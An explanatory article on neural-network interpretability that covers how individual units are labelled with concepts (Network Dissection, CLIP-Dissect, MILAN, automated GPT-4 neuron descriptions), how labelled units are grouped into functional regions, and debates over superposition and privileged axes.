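# Labelling individual units with concepts and grouping them into functional regions

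## What it means to label a unit and to call a set of units a region

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. A training process, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers (the weights) that those operations use, so nobody knows in advance what a given part of the network does. Interpretability researchers try to find out afterwards. One method is to label each of the network's smallest working parts, or units, with a word or phrase for what it responds to, such as "dog" or "Texas", then group units with related labels and treat each group as a region that does one job. Identifying regions is harder than labelling units, mostly because units can have similar labels without working together.

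### Units, activations and layers

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) studies VGG-16, a typical image network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as airfields and ski resorts. The network receives a photograph as a grid of pixel values and processes it through 13 convolutional layers, then three fully connected layers. Each layer after the first takes the previous layer's output as its input.

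A convolutional layer consists of channels. Each channel applies a small block of weights, called a filter, at every position of its input and outputs one number, called an activation, for each position. The grid of these activations is the channel's activation map. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels, so it produces 512 activation maps for each photograph. If a channel responds to aeroplanes, the high activations in its map lie roughly where the aeroplane is in the picture.

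A neuron in a fully connected layer has no map. It multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function:

activation = φ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

A common choice for φ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With weights 2 and −1, a constant of −1 and inputs 3 and 4, the sum and the activation are both 1. If the second input rises to 6, the sum falls to −1 and the activation is 0. Here, "unit" means either one channel of a convolutional layer or one neuron of a fully connected layer.

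Language models also have units. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a list of numbers for each token. Each layer first moves information between tokens, in a part called attention, and then processes every token separately, in a part called the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The MLP expands the token's list into a longer one, applies a nonlinear function, and shrinks the result back to the original length. The units are the entries of the longer list. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) define a neuron the same way in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, has 14,336 units in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in all. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) set out to describe every one. Each unit has one activation per token, so a text of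 95 tokens yields 95 activations per unit.

We label the longer list rather than the other numbers in the layer because the nonlinear function acts on each of its entries separately, which encourages the network to line up meaningful quantities with single entries during training. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the MLP's final output lacks this property. There is therefore less reason to label the entries of that output one by one.

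A functional region is a set of units that together do an identifiable job, wherever they sit. It need not be a patch of neighbouring units, like an area on a brain scan, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Shuffling the neurons, along with their weights, would leave the network's outputs unchanged.

### The procedure in four steps

1. Run a probe dataset through the trained network and record the activations. The dataset may consist of images in which people or software have marked the objects, or of text excerpts. The weights stay fixed throughout.

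2. Label each unit. With a fixed list of concepts, this means scoring every concept against the unit's activations and keeping the best match.

3. Group the labelled units. Someone may do this by hand, putting "snow", "ice" and "ski slope" together, or leave it to a clustering algorithm that measures how close the labels are in meaning. The result is a label-based group.

4. Test the groups, by changing the activations of the units in a group and measuring what happens to the network's output.

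*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) puts the labelling step into a general form. Write f(x) for the unit's activation on input x, and let c(x) be 1 if concept c is present in x and 0 if it is absent. The label is then the concept in the list C with the highest similarity:

label = argmax over c in C of sim(f, c)

For sim, some methods use correlation, and others use the unit's accuracy as a detector of the concept. Some methods for image networks, including Network Dissection, use the overlap between the area where a channel is active and the area that the concept covers. Where the similarity measure needs one number per image, researchers commonly reduce a channel's map to its average or maximum, which discards the positions. The formula always returns a concept, however poor the match, so the mapmaker has to set a minimum score (the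 label threshold) below which a unit stays unlabelled. For written descriptions, a language model reads the texts on which the unit was most active and composes a phrase, so the list of candidates is open-ended.

The usual test is ablation, which means switching units off. Bau and colleagues set the chosen units' output to zero without changing or retraining the rest of the network. Arora and colleagues mostly set each unit to its average activation over a dataset instead. Setting units to zero is simpler, but if a unit's activation is normally far from zero, this can put later layers into a state that no real input would produce. A drop in performance may then reflect that unusual state more than the loss of the unit. Researchers can also scale activations up or down, which is called steering.

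Grouping can also come before labelling. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first groups units by what drives them and what they contribute to the output, then describes each group in words.

### Similar response, similar effect, necessity

A person who calls a set of units a region may be claiming that the units respond to similar inputs, that they have similar effects on later layers, or that the network needs them for a given job. To see how much these claims can differ, suppose an image network outputs "pet shop" whenever a certain score is above 2, and the score is a weighted sum of four units' activations.

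| Unit | Activation if a dog is present | Activation if a birdcage is present | Weight in the "pet shop" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | +2 |
| B | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 3 | +2 |

Units A, B and C respond identically, so any labelling method would call all three "dog" and any grouping by label would put them together. But when a dog appears, A adds 6 to the score, B subtracts 3, and C does nothing. Unit D, labelled "birdcage", has the same effect as A. Grouping by effect would therefore put A and D together and leave B and C in separate groups.

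In a photograph with both a dog and a birdcage, the score is 6 − 3 + 0 + 6 = 9. Removing either A or D lowers it to 3, which still means a pet shop, but removing both lowers it to −3. The pair is therefore necessary, although neither unit is necessary on its own. In a photograph with a dog and no cage, the score is 3, and A is necessary on its own. Whether units are necessary always depends on which set of units is removed, the job and the range of inputs, so a claim that leaves out any of these is hard to check.

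A unit's function is what it contributes to the rest of the computation. Similar response is not a claim about function, because response data describe only the unit's own activation. Unit C would keep its "dog" label whatever the later layers did with its activation, even if they did nothing. Claims about effect and necessity concern what happens downstream, so they can be claims about function. A unit that is active on dogs is still a sensible place to start looking for whatever the network uses to recognise dogs, but the label doesn't show that the network uses that unit to do so.

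The distinction appears in much of the literature under different names. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) call measures of similar response "upstream" and measures of similar effect "downstream". One upstream measure is how strongly two units' activations vary together across the dataset. A downstream measure might be whether small changes in the two units would push the network's outputs the same way. The philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2023) holds in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that a part of a model represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and if removing or manipulating it takes away or changes the concept's role in the prediction. This strict standard rules out units like C.

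In language models, what a component responds to and how it affects the output can differ in subject as well as in strength. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a component that is active on text about business and competition and makes words related to war more likely in the output. Its inputs alone would suggest the label "business" and its outputs alone the label "war", but together they suggest trade wars and bidding wars.

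A group's name can shift from describing what its units respond to to claiming what they cause, and the shift is easy to miss. When Arora and colleagues traced how Llama answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they gave their groups names such as "Texas" and "say a capital". "Texas" could simply describe what the units respond to, but "say a capital" implies an effect on the model's output. They picked out the units using automatic descriptions based on texts that activate them, so the effect needed separate evidence. They looked for it by steering each group and recording how the model's answer changed.

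Even a successful ablation does not show how the region works. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks claims about what a network represents on six levels. The lowest is that some information is present in the activations. The fifth is that intervening changes behaviour, and the sixth is that an explanation correctly predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to.

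### What the map is for

A labelled map lets a person search 458,752 units, which are too many to read through. Choi and colleagues want to use such labels to uncover spurious correlations a model learned in training, bring out knowledge that its answers do not show, and find the source of a known fault. Once the responsible units are known, someone can try to edit the behaviour by turning them down or off. Bau and colleagues apply the same idea to networks that generate pictures, where a user could add or remove trees and doors by changing the corresponding units. Arora and colleagues are interested in oversight, because a monitor on a model's internal activations might pick up reasoning that never appears in its written answer.

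These uses do not all need the same claim. Monitoring for a concept needs only a claim of response, provided the units are reliably active when the concept is present. Editing needs a claim of effect. An auditor who wants to switch off a capability and be sure it is gone needs a claim of necessity and some assurance that no other units can produce the capability instead.

A network can also be divided up using its connection weights alone. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) takes this approach in the hope that engineers could then inspect a network module by module and combine what they learn. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) describe the method in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. Each neuron or channel becomes a point in a graph, and a line joins two points if the network connects them. The strength of the line is the absolute value of the weight between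 two neurons, or the sum of the absolute values of the filter weights between two channels. An algorithm then divides the graph into groups with strong connections inside them and weak connections between them.

This grouping requires no images or text to be run through the network, so the choice of probe data cannot bias the result. However, the groups have only numbers, not names, because strong connections show that some units can influence others but not what that influence is about. Taking absolute values also discards the difference between a unit that excites another and one that suppresses it. Hod and colleagues therefore test the groups by running the network. They test for importance (whether removing a group hurts performance) and coherence (whether its members respond to the same features of the input).

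### Units with several meanings, and the main alternative

The procedure assumes that a short label can sum up a unit, and for many units it cannot. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated concepts. A unit that is active on both poodles and terriers is not polysemantic on that basis, because a single broader concept covers both. Freiesleben discusses an image unit for which computer-generated pictures seem to show cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. Each picture was designed to activate the unit as strongly as possible. Estimates of how common polysemantic units are vary with the network and the method.

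One explanation is that a network may have to keep track of more concepts than it has units, so they cannot each have their own unit, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) called it superposition when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Shi and colleagues work through an example with two dimensions and three concepts, dog, car and bee, whose directions are 120 degrees apart in the plane. A dog produces the pair of activations (1, 0), a car (−0.5, 0.87) and a bee (−0.5, −0.87).

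The first unit now changes its output for all three concepts and the second for two of them, so neither has a clean label. A later layer can still recover the concept by measuring how well the pair of activations lines up with each concept's direction. For a dog, the match is 1 with the dog direction and −0.5 with the other two, and a ReLU sets the negative values to zero. The scheme suits concepts that rarely occur together. It fails if all three appear at equal strength, because their pairs then add up to (0, 0), the same as for an empty picture.

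A unit can respond to several concepts even when there are enough units for each concept to have its own. With two concepts and two units, for example, both units respond to both concepts if the directions for the concepts sit at 45 degrees to the units. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between the directions, and treat polysemantic units as a result of which axes one reads.

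If directions carry the meaning, researchers can try to label them instead of units. A learned feature is a direction found by an auxiliary network, most commonly a sparse autoencoder. Researchers train the autoencoder to rebuild a layer's activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a list. The list has many more directions than the vector has entries, so concepts that shared a unit may each get their own direction. A transcoder uses a similarly long list but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. Learned features have activations, so researchers can label, group and ablate them much as they do units.

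Researchers disagree about whether sparse autoencoder features are a better starting point than units. A sparse autoencoder requires extra training and may split one concept among several features. It also reconstructs the activations only approximately, leaving the part it misses unlabelled. Arora and colleagues cite these problems as reasons to return to units, which are often polysemantic but are the quantities the network computes with.

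## Labelling units against annotated images

A program can label a network's units without anyone looking at them if people have already outlined and named the things in a set of images. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) developed a way to do this for convolutional channels. Their method treats each unit as if it were outlining one kind of thing in a photograph, and scores it by how well its outlines match the annotations. The networks in the paper are long out of date, but the procedure shows clearly what such a label means, and later researchers have repeated and revised the main experiment.

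### The Broden dataset

The probe dataset is Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled". Bau and colleagues built it by merging five existing image collections to cover concepts ranging from colours to whole scenes.

| Kind of concept | Number of concepts | Average images per concept | What a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | The whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | Outlined pixels |
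| Part | 234 | 854 | Outlined pixels |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | Outlined pixels |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | The whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | Single pixels, named by software |

These numbers add up to 1,376, but the paper gives a total of 1,197 concepts, presumably because some words appear under more than one kind.

When merging the collections, the researchers combined synonyms, ignored position words such as "left" and "top", and dropped any concept with fewer than ten images. A pixel can have several labels, so one originally annotated "left front cat leg" is labelled "cat" and "leg", and also "black" if it is that colour. A unit that is active on the legs of black cats could therefore match any of the three.

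The method can only assign labels that are in the list, so a different annotated dataset may give the same unit a different label. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, gives "the corner of a room" as an example of a concept that Broden lacks. The method may also fail to label a very specific unit, such as one active only on the legs of wooden stools, because the unit overlaps too little of the area marked "chair".

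### From activation map to label

After recording a unit's activations on every Broden image, the program finds the level that only 0.5% of them exceed. This is the unit's activation threshold, T:

P(activation > T) = 0.005

Suppose the unit's map is 13 by 13 and there are 60,000 images. That gives 10.14 million activations, and T is the level that 50,700 of them exceed. Each unit needs its own threshold because some units produce much larger numbers than others. Under this rule, every unit counts as active over the same small share of positions, however selective it is. Zhou and colleagues found that with a looser threshold, more units get general labels such as colours.

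The activation map is much coarser than the photograph, so the program enlarges it to the size of the annotations. It places each activation at the centre of the image patch that determines it, then fills in the pixels between by averaging the nearest values, weighted by distance (bilinear interpolation). The pixels where the enlarged map reaches T form the unit's mask. If the unit responds to something off-centre in its patch, the mask can be a few pixels out of place.

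The program now compares the mask with each concept in turn. For unit k and concept c, the score is

IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L꜀(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L꜀(x)|

x is an image, Mₖ(x) is the unit's mask on it, L꜀(x) is the set of pixels labelled with concept c, and the bars count pixels. Both sums are taken across the dataset before dividing, so activity on images without the concept lowers the score. Suppose a unit's mask exactly covers a 1,000-pixel dog in one image and 1,000 pixels of a sofa in another. If the dataset has no other dogs, the unit's IoU for "dog" is 1,000/2,000, or 0.5. The sums leave out images that have no label of the same kind as c. Otherwise, every striped image that nobody had annotated for texture would lower the score of a unit that responds to stripes.

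Bau and colleagues set the label threshold at 0.04 and call a unit that exceeds it a detector for the concept. If several concepts pass, they keep the one with the highest score. Consider a unit whose mask covers 5,000 pixels across the dataset:

| | Area of concept | Overlap with mask | Combined area | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept A | 20,000 | 3,000 | 22,000 | 0.136 |
| Concept B | 10,000 | 1,500 | 13,500 | 0.111 |

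Both concepts pass, but the method labels the unit A and discards B. B accounts for 30% of the mask, and if the two concepts never share a pixel, A and B together account for 90%. The map would label the unit A, though "A, and about half as often B" would describe it more fully.

Even label A is a loose fit. The mask covers only 15% of the pixels that belong to A, and 40% of the mask lies outside A. An overlap of 962 pixels, under a fifth of the mask, would still have scored 0.04. Differences in size partly explain the low scores, because a mask that covers 0.5% of the pixels cannot score above 0.05 against a concept that covers 10% of them, even if the whole mask lies inside the concept. A score of 0.25 is high for this method, and Zhou and colleagues single out units for buses and aeroplanes that score above that level as good detectors. Freiesleben, however, judges the evidence that single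 units represent human concepts to be very weak, partly because the units often respond only weakly to the concepts they are supposed to represent.

To compare whole layers, Bau and colleagues count unique detectors, the number of different concepts assigned to at least one unit. Five units labelled "dog" add one to the count. The counts depend on the label threshold, but they report that the ranking of networks stays about the same when the threshold changes.

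Much of the 2017 work used this count to compare networks. Colours and textures dominated the early layers, and objects and parts became more common in the later ones. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained to recognise single objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors. Zhou and colleagues point out that the count tends to favour large networks, since more units mean more chances to match a concept. Further training can also change a unit's label. When they trained an object-recognition network further on scenes, only 139 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer kept the same concept. One unit changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls.

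### A check by human raters

To find out whether the labels made sense to people, the researchers used AlexNet, an early image network with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5), trained on 205 kinds of scene. People had already written short descriptions of its units after looking at the image patches that activated each unit most. Raters paid through Amazon Mechanical Turk first decided whether each description was valid, and units with a valid description counted as interpretable.

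For those units only, raters then saw a phrase and 15 images with the most activating patches highlighted, and answered yes or no to whether the phrase described most of the patches. The phrases were a mix of human descriptions and the method's labels, in random order, and the raters did not know which were which.

| Layer | Interpretable units | Human descriptions accepted | Method's labels accepted |
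|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The 71% at conv5 is a share of the 194 interpretable units, so raters accepted labels for about 138 units, or 54% of the layer. At conv1 they accepted labels for about 21 of 96 units, or 22%. The method therefore worked poorly at the start of the network and best where people also found the units easiest to describe.

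Some of the gap comes from the concept list. Bau and colleagues say that Broden's colours and textures could match only a minority of the interpretable conv1 units well. Even at conv5, raters accepted 39% of the texture labels, against 75% of the object labels. They accepted 96% of the human descriptions of the texture units. In some cases, the method and people named different aspects of the same pattern. The method labelled one unit "chequered" where people had written "windows", and another "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines".

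The raters saw only the patches that activated each unit most. An accepted label therefore means that the phrase fits those patches. The unit might still be inactive on most examples of the concept, or respond more weakly to other things.

### Rotating the layer

A more basic worry is that almost any mixture of units might match some concept, in which case there would be nothing special about labelling individual units. An earlier study had reported no difference in interpretability between single units and random combinations of them. Bau and colleagues tested this claim on the 256 units of AlexNet's conv5.

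At each position in an image, the layer outputs 256 numbers, which one can treat as the coordinates of a point in a space with 256 axes, one per unit. Rotating the axes gives the same point new coordinates. With two units, one for dogs and one for cars, a rotation of 45 degrees would produce these new axes:

first new axis = 0.71 × dog + 0.71 × car

second new axis = 0.71 × car − 0.71 × dog

The first new axis is active on both dogs and cars, so neither word describes it well. The second is positive for cars and negative for dogs. In a random rotation of 256 units, every new axis mixes all of them, with weights around 1/16 in size.

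The rotation loses no information, because it preserves the distances between points and an extra step can reverse it before the next layer. Suppose the original network computes g(f(x)), where f is everything up to conv5 and g is the rest. If Q is the rotation, the rotated version computes g(QᵀQf(x)). Since QᵀQ is the identity, both versions make the same predictions.

After the rotation, Bau and colleagues labelled the 256 new axes as if they were units and found 80% fewer unique detectors. Smaller rotations reduced the number less. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two other versions of AlexNet and found clearly fewer unique detectors in both. To check that a network can learn from rotated activations without the rotation first being reversed, they retrained the layers after conv5 from scratch. The network reached 51.7% accuracy with rotated activations and 51.9%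 without rotation.

The result supports labelling units in this network, since units match concepts from the list far more often than random directions do. It does not show that units are the best directions to label, because random directions are a weak baseline, and a carefully chosen set of directions might match more concepts.

The result also does not show that the labelled units contribute to the network's predictions, which would take a test such as ablation. The original and rotated networks make the same predictions, although one has five times as many unique detectors as the other, so the number of labels is a poor guide to what a network can do. Ordinary training can produce a similar mismatch. Adding batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations during training, considerably reduced the number of detectors, while accuracy went from 50.0% to 50.5%.

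### Why units are privileged directions

A set of axes is privileged if something about the network makes those directions different from all the others. For image networks, as for MLPs, the leading explanation is that a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. For example, a ReLU turns two units with the values (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0). The ReLU leaves this unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Swapping the two units or doubling one of them before the ReLU, then reversing the change afterwards, still gives (1, 0).

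Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, prove that this holds in general for the ReLU. Reordering the units and multiplying them by positive numbers are the only reversible linear changes before a ReLU that a linear change after it can compensate for. If this explains the 80% drop, the drop should depend on the ReLU, so they repeated the rotation experiment on three newer networks trained to recognise objects.

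| Network | ReLU at the output of the layers tested? | Share of units with a label, as rotation increases |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Yes | Falls |
| ResNet-50, retrained without that ReLU | No | Stays about the same |
| ConvNeXt | No | Rises |

This limits the 2017 conclusion considerably. In the two networks without an output ReLU, the units matched concepts no better than random directions did, and in ConvNeXt they did worse. These networks also had far fewer units that matched any concept, so a rotation had fewer matches to remove. Anyone labelling the units of a new network should therefore check where its nonlinear functions are and ideally run the rotation test on the layer being labelled.

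Changing the activation function can even move the privileged directions away from the units. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes networks with activation functions designed to favour other directions. After training, the activations clustered around those directions instead of the units. Whether units are privileged in such networks therefore seems to depend on the activation function. Even when a network has privileged axes, concepts often fail to line up with them, according to *Toy Models of Superposition*.

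The nonlinear function is probably not the whole explanation. Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, used networks' activations to predict one person's brain responses to photographs, then measured how much of the prediction came from a small number of units. In some networks, a few units contributed much more to the prediction than a few random directions could, even in layers with no nonlinear function at the output. Among networks of the same design, the effect was stronger in those trained to match pictures with text than in those trained to sort pictures into classes. One possible cause is the training algorithm, since common algorithms keep a separate running record for each weight and so do not treat all directions alike. These results do not contradict those of Godfrey and colleagues, because predicting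 brain responses is a different test from matching a list of concepts.

If units are privileged, separately trained networks might end up with similar ones. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found consistent axes across image networks with different designs and training goals, and between those networks and brains. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that under certain conditions this has to happen. Suppose that, at two neighbouring layers, one network's values are weighted sums of the other's, plus constants. The units that the task makes use of must then match one to one, apart from their order and scale. For a ReLU unit, being used means that the data push its value across zero and that the next layer reads it. The share of matching units is at least

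(smallest number of used units that the task requires) / (number of units in the layer)

If a layer has 256 units and the task requires at least 200, at least 78% of the units must match. Real networks never meet the conditions exactly, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove approximate versions.

Some evidence suggests that the shared axes help performance. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 networks to classify small photographs while pushing one layer's axes towards or away from those of a reference network. The networks pushed towards the reference were more accurate, and the gap was largest in the deeper layers. Some of the gap may have arisen because pushing the other networks away made them less accurate.

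None of this makes the shared units easy to name, since two networks could share a polysemantic unit.

### Units compared with well-chosen directions

The 2017 experiment compared units only with random rotations. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) added a comparison with the best rotation they could find, in 12 language models. They studied the list of numbers that each model holds for a token between layers, rather than the MLP units. No nonlinear function acts on single entries in this list.

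For each target, they found the axis that correlated with it most strongly on one part of the data, then measured the correlation on the rest. The targets included the axes of other language models and linguistic properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is. When the targets were other models' axes, the average correlation was 0.27 for the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but it appeared in all 12 pairs of models. For the linguistic properties, the average correlation was 0.018 to 0.054 higher for the original axes.

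The best rotation beat the original axes in all 12 models and on every target, mostly by a wide margin. Single axes in these models therefore have some meaning, but most of the structure that interests researchers lies in other directions. The advantage over random rotations was close to zero before training and grew during training, so the models mostly learn it. de Varda and colleagues note that the original axes of convolutional image networks come much closer to the best rotation, which makes labelling single units more reasonable there.

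*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) describes an earlier experiment on image networks in which directions (weighted combinations of units) captured coherent features better, on average, than single units did. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) adapts the rotation test by searching for a rotation of a layer, rather than choosing one at random, so that only one or a few axes are active at each position in an image. The search requires no annotations, but people still have to work out what the new axes mean.

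*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) suggests that units which are often active while the other units are inactive should be the easiest to interpret. If so, a layer may contain some units worth labelling individually and others better described as parts of a combination.

The dispute over sparse autoencoder features is hard to settle, partly because there is no agreed measure of how interpretable a direction is. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared several common measures on features from image networks. The measures did not correlate with one another or with how well a language model could predict a feature's activations from a written explanation of it. A set of directions that scores higher than another on one measure may therefore score lower on a different one,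 and the number of unique detectors is only one possible measure.

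## Labelling units with written descriptions

Adding a concept to Network Dissection's list requires annotating images again. In 2020, Bau, Zhu and colleagues used a segmentation model to outline concepts instead, but the list was still limited to concepts the model had been trained to segment. Later methods need no outlines. Some choose a unit's label from thousands of ordinary words, and others compose a phrase. This wider choice makes the labels harder to check, because there are no annotations to compare them with.

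### Matching units to words

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) replaces the annotations with CLIP, a pair of networks trained on images and their captions. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. Training makes the two lists more alike for matching images and captions and less alike for mismatched ones. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a score for how well any word fits any image.

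1. Choose probe images, which need no labels, and a list of candidate words. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP scores every word against every image.

2. Run the same images through the network under study and reduce each unit's activation map to its average. Each unit now has one number per image.

3. Compare those numbers with each word's CLIP scores for the same images, and label the unit with the word that matches best.

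The accuracy of the labels depends heavily on how the last step measures a match. Oikarinen and Weng tested four measures on the final layer of ResNet-50, where each unit stands for one of 1,000 classes, so the right label is the class name. With the class names as candidates, cosine similarity (based on the angle between the two lists of numbers) gave the right label for only 10% of units, averaged over four sets of probe images. They suspect it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. The best measure uses only the 100 most activating images and lowers the scores of words that would fit most units. It averaged 77%, and reached 95% when the probe images resembled the network's training data.

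On a scene network, the method correctly labelled 58% of the 267 final-layer units whose class names appear in Broden, compared with 44% for Network Dissection. It took under four minutes to label five layers of ResNet-50, while Network Dissection took more than four hours. Units in the middle of a network have no known correct label, so Oikarinen and Weng judged the descriptions of 500 randomly chosen ones and found about 65% to be a good match.

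CLIP-Dissect can name things that are missing from the probe images. Using a set of small pictures with no birds, it found the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. It identified two heron units from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. An overlap score cannot do this, because the overlap with an absent concept is always zero. But a label based on such indirect resemblance needs to be checked on pictures of the named thing.

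Because CLIP-Dissect ignores positions, it works less well for colours and textures. The method also depends on what CLIP has learned, so it may fail on specialised material such as astronomical images. Many units also need more than one word to describe them.

### Composing a phrase

One unit in a scene network is active on patches of grass near animals, but not on grass without animals nearby. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, use it to show why they wanted whole phrases. Their method, MILAN, starts from the 15 images that activate a unit most, with a mask over the regions where its activation is in the top 1%. Call this set of regions E. The method looks for the description d with the highest value of

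log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

The first term measures how likely a person is to describe these regions with d. The second measures how likely a person is to use d regardless of the unit, and subtracting it penalises phrases that fit almost everything. With λ = 1, the formula is the pointwise mutual information between the description and the regions. Hernandez and colleagues set λ to 0.2, because the full penalty also discouraged words like "the" and produced clumsy phrases.

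Suppose people would describe a unit's regions as "objects" with probability 0.4 and as "dogs" with probability 0.3. They would use "objects" for 20% of all units, but "dogs" for only 1%. On the first term alone, "objects" scores higher, at −0.92 against −1.20 for "dogs" (using natural logarithms). Including the second term changes the scores to −0.59 for "objects" and −0.28 for "dogs", so "dogs" becomes the chosen label.

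To estimate the probabilities, the researchers took about 20,000 units from seven image networks and asked three people to describe what each unit's regions had in common. They trained a captioning network on the answers to estimate the first term, and a small language model to estimate the second. For a new unit, the captioning network generates 50 descriptions and the formula re-ranks them.

They then compared the results with human descriptions of networks left out of training, using a measure of similarity in meaning where higher is better. MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38 on four networks, Network Dissection 0.21 to 0.25, and the captioning network without the penalty 0.27 to 0.34. The penalty helped, though only slightly on one of the networks.

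MILAN's mistakes include calling brass instruments noodle dishes and using vague phrases such as "similar color patterns". Its description of a unit that people had described as "dog faces and cupcakes" left out the cupcakes. *CoSy* (2024) points out that MILAN's need for a hand-collected dataset limits its use on other kinds of data. CLIP-Dissect doesn't need such a dataset, but someone has to supply a list of candidate descriptions.

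### One model describes, another predicts

For language models, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, handed both the writing and the checking to GPT-4. They described all 307,200 MLP units of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, set out the procedure:

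1. Run 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and record every unit's activation on every token.

2. For each unit, give GPT-4 the five excerpts that contain its highest activations, with the activation beside each token. In this role GPT-4 is the explainer, and it writes a short description.

3. Give GPT-4 the description and some new excerpts, without the activations. It is now the simulator, and it predicts the activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10.

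4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the description's score.

A correlation of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activations, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. Here is an invented example with five tokens and two candidate descriptions:

| | She | flew | to | Texas | yesterday | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
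| Actual activation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted from "US states" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted from "travel" | 0 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

Subtracting the means gives (−2, 0, −2, 6, −2) for the actual activations and (−2, −2, −2, 8, −2) for "US states". Multiplying these token by token and adding up gives 4 + 0 + 4 + 48 + 4 = 60. The squares of the two rows add up to 48 and 80, so the correlation is

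60 / √(48 × 80) = 0.97

For "travel", the same calculation gives 26 / √(48 × 48) = 0.54, mainly because the simulator predicted a high activation on "flew". The score does not depend on scale. If the simulator had predicted 5 instead of 10 on "Texas", "US states" would still have scored 0.97.

A third description, "place names", would lead to the same predictions as "US states" on this sentence and so get the same score. To separate the two, we need a sentence naming a place that isn't a US state. Suppose we add "She flew to Paris yesterday", where the activations are 0, 2, 0, 0 and 0. Over all ten tokens, "US states" scores 0.94 and "place names" drops to 0.58. The score can therefore show that a description is too broad only if the test text includes something that fits the description but doesn't activate the unit.

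OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the GPT-2 descriptions scored poorly, and that over 1,000 units had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, though most of them were not very interesting. Choi and colleagues give the average score as 0.151. Some units may have no short description, but GPT-4's limits as an explainer also lowered the scores, since people still wrote better descriptions.

The format of the examples also mattered. Lee and colleagues gave the explainer the plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens, instead of showing an activation beside every token. This cut the prompt's length by more than half. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.21, but with GPT-4 it hardly changed.

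### Describing every unit of Llama 3.1

Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, kept the explainer and simulator but trained cheaper models for both roles. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B can be strongly positive or negative, so they described each unit's positive and negative activations separately. One unit, for example, has its lowest activations on text about the Pacific Northwest and some of its highest on phrases like "east coast".

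1. Search a large collection of chat logs and web pages for the excerpts with a unit's highest activations, and separately for those with its lowest.

2. Give the explainer 10 to 20 of these excerpts with the most active tokens marked, and have it write a description. Repeat this 25 times, varying the excerpts.

3. Score all 25 descriptions with the simulator on excerpts that the explainer did not receive, and keep the best.

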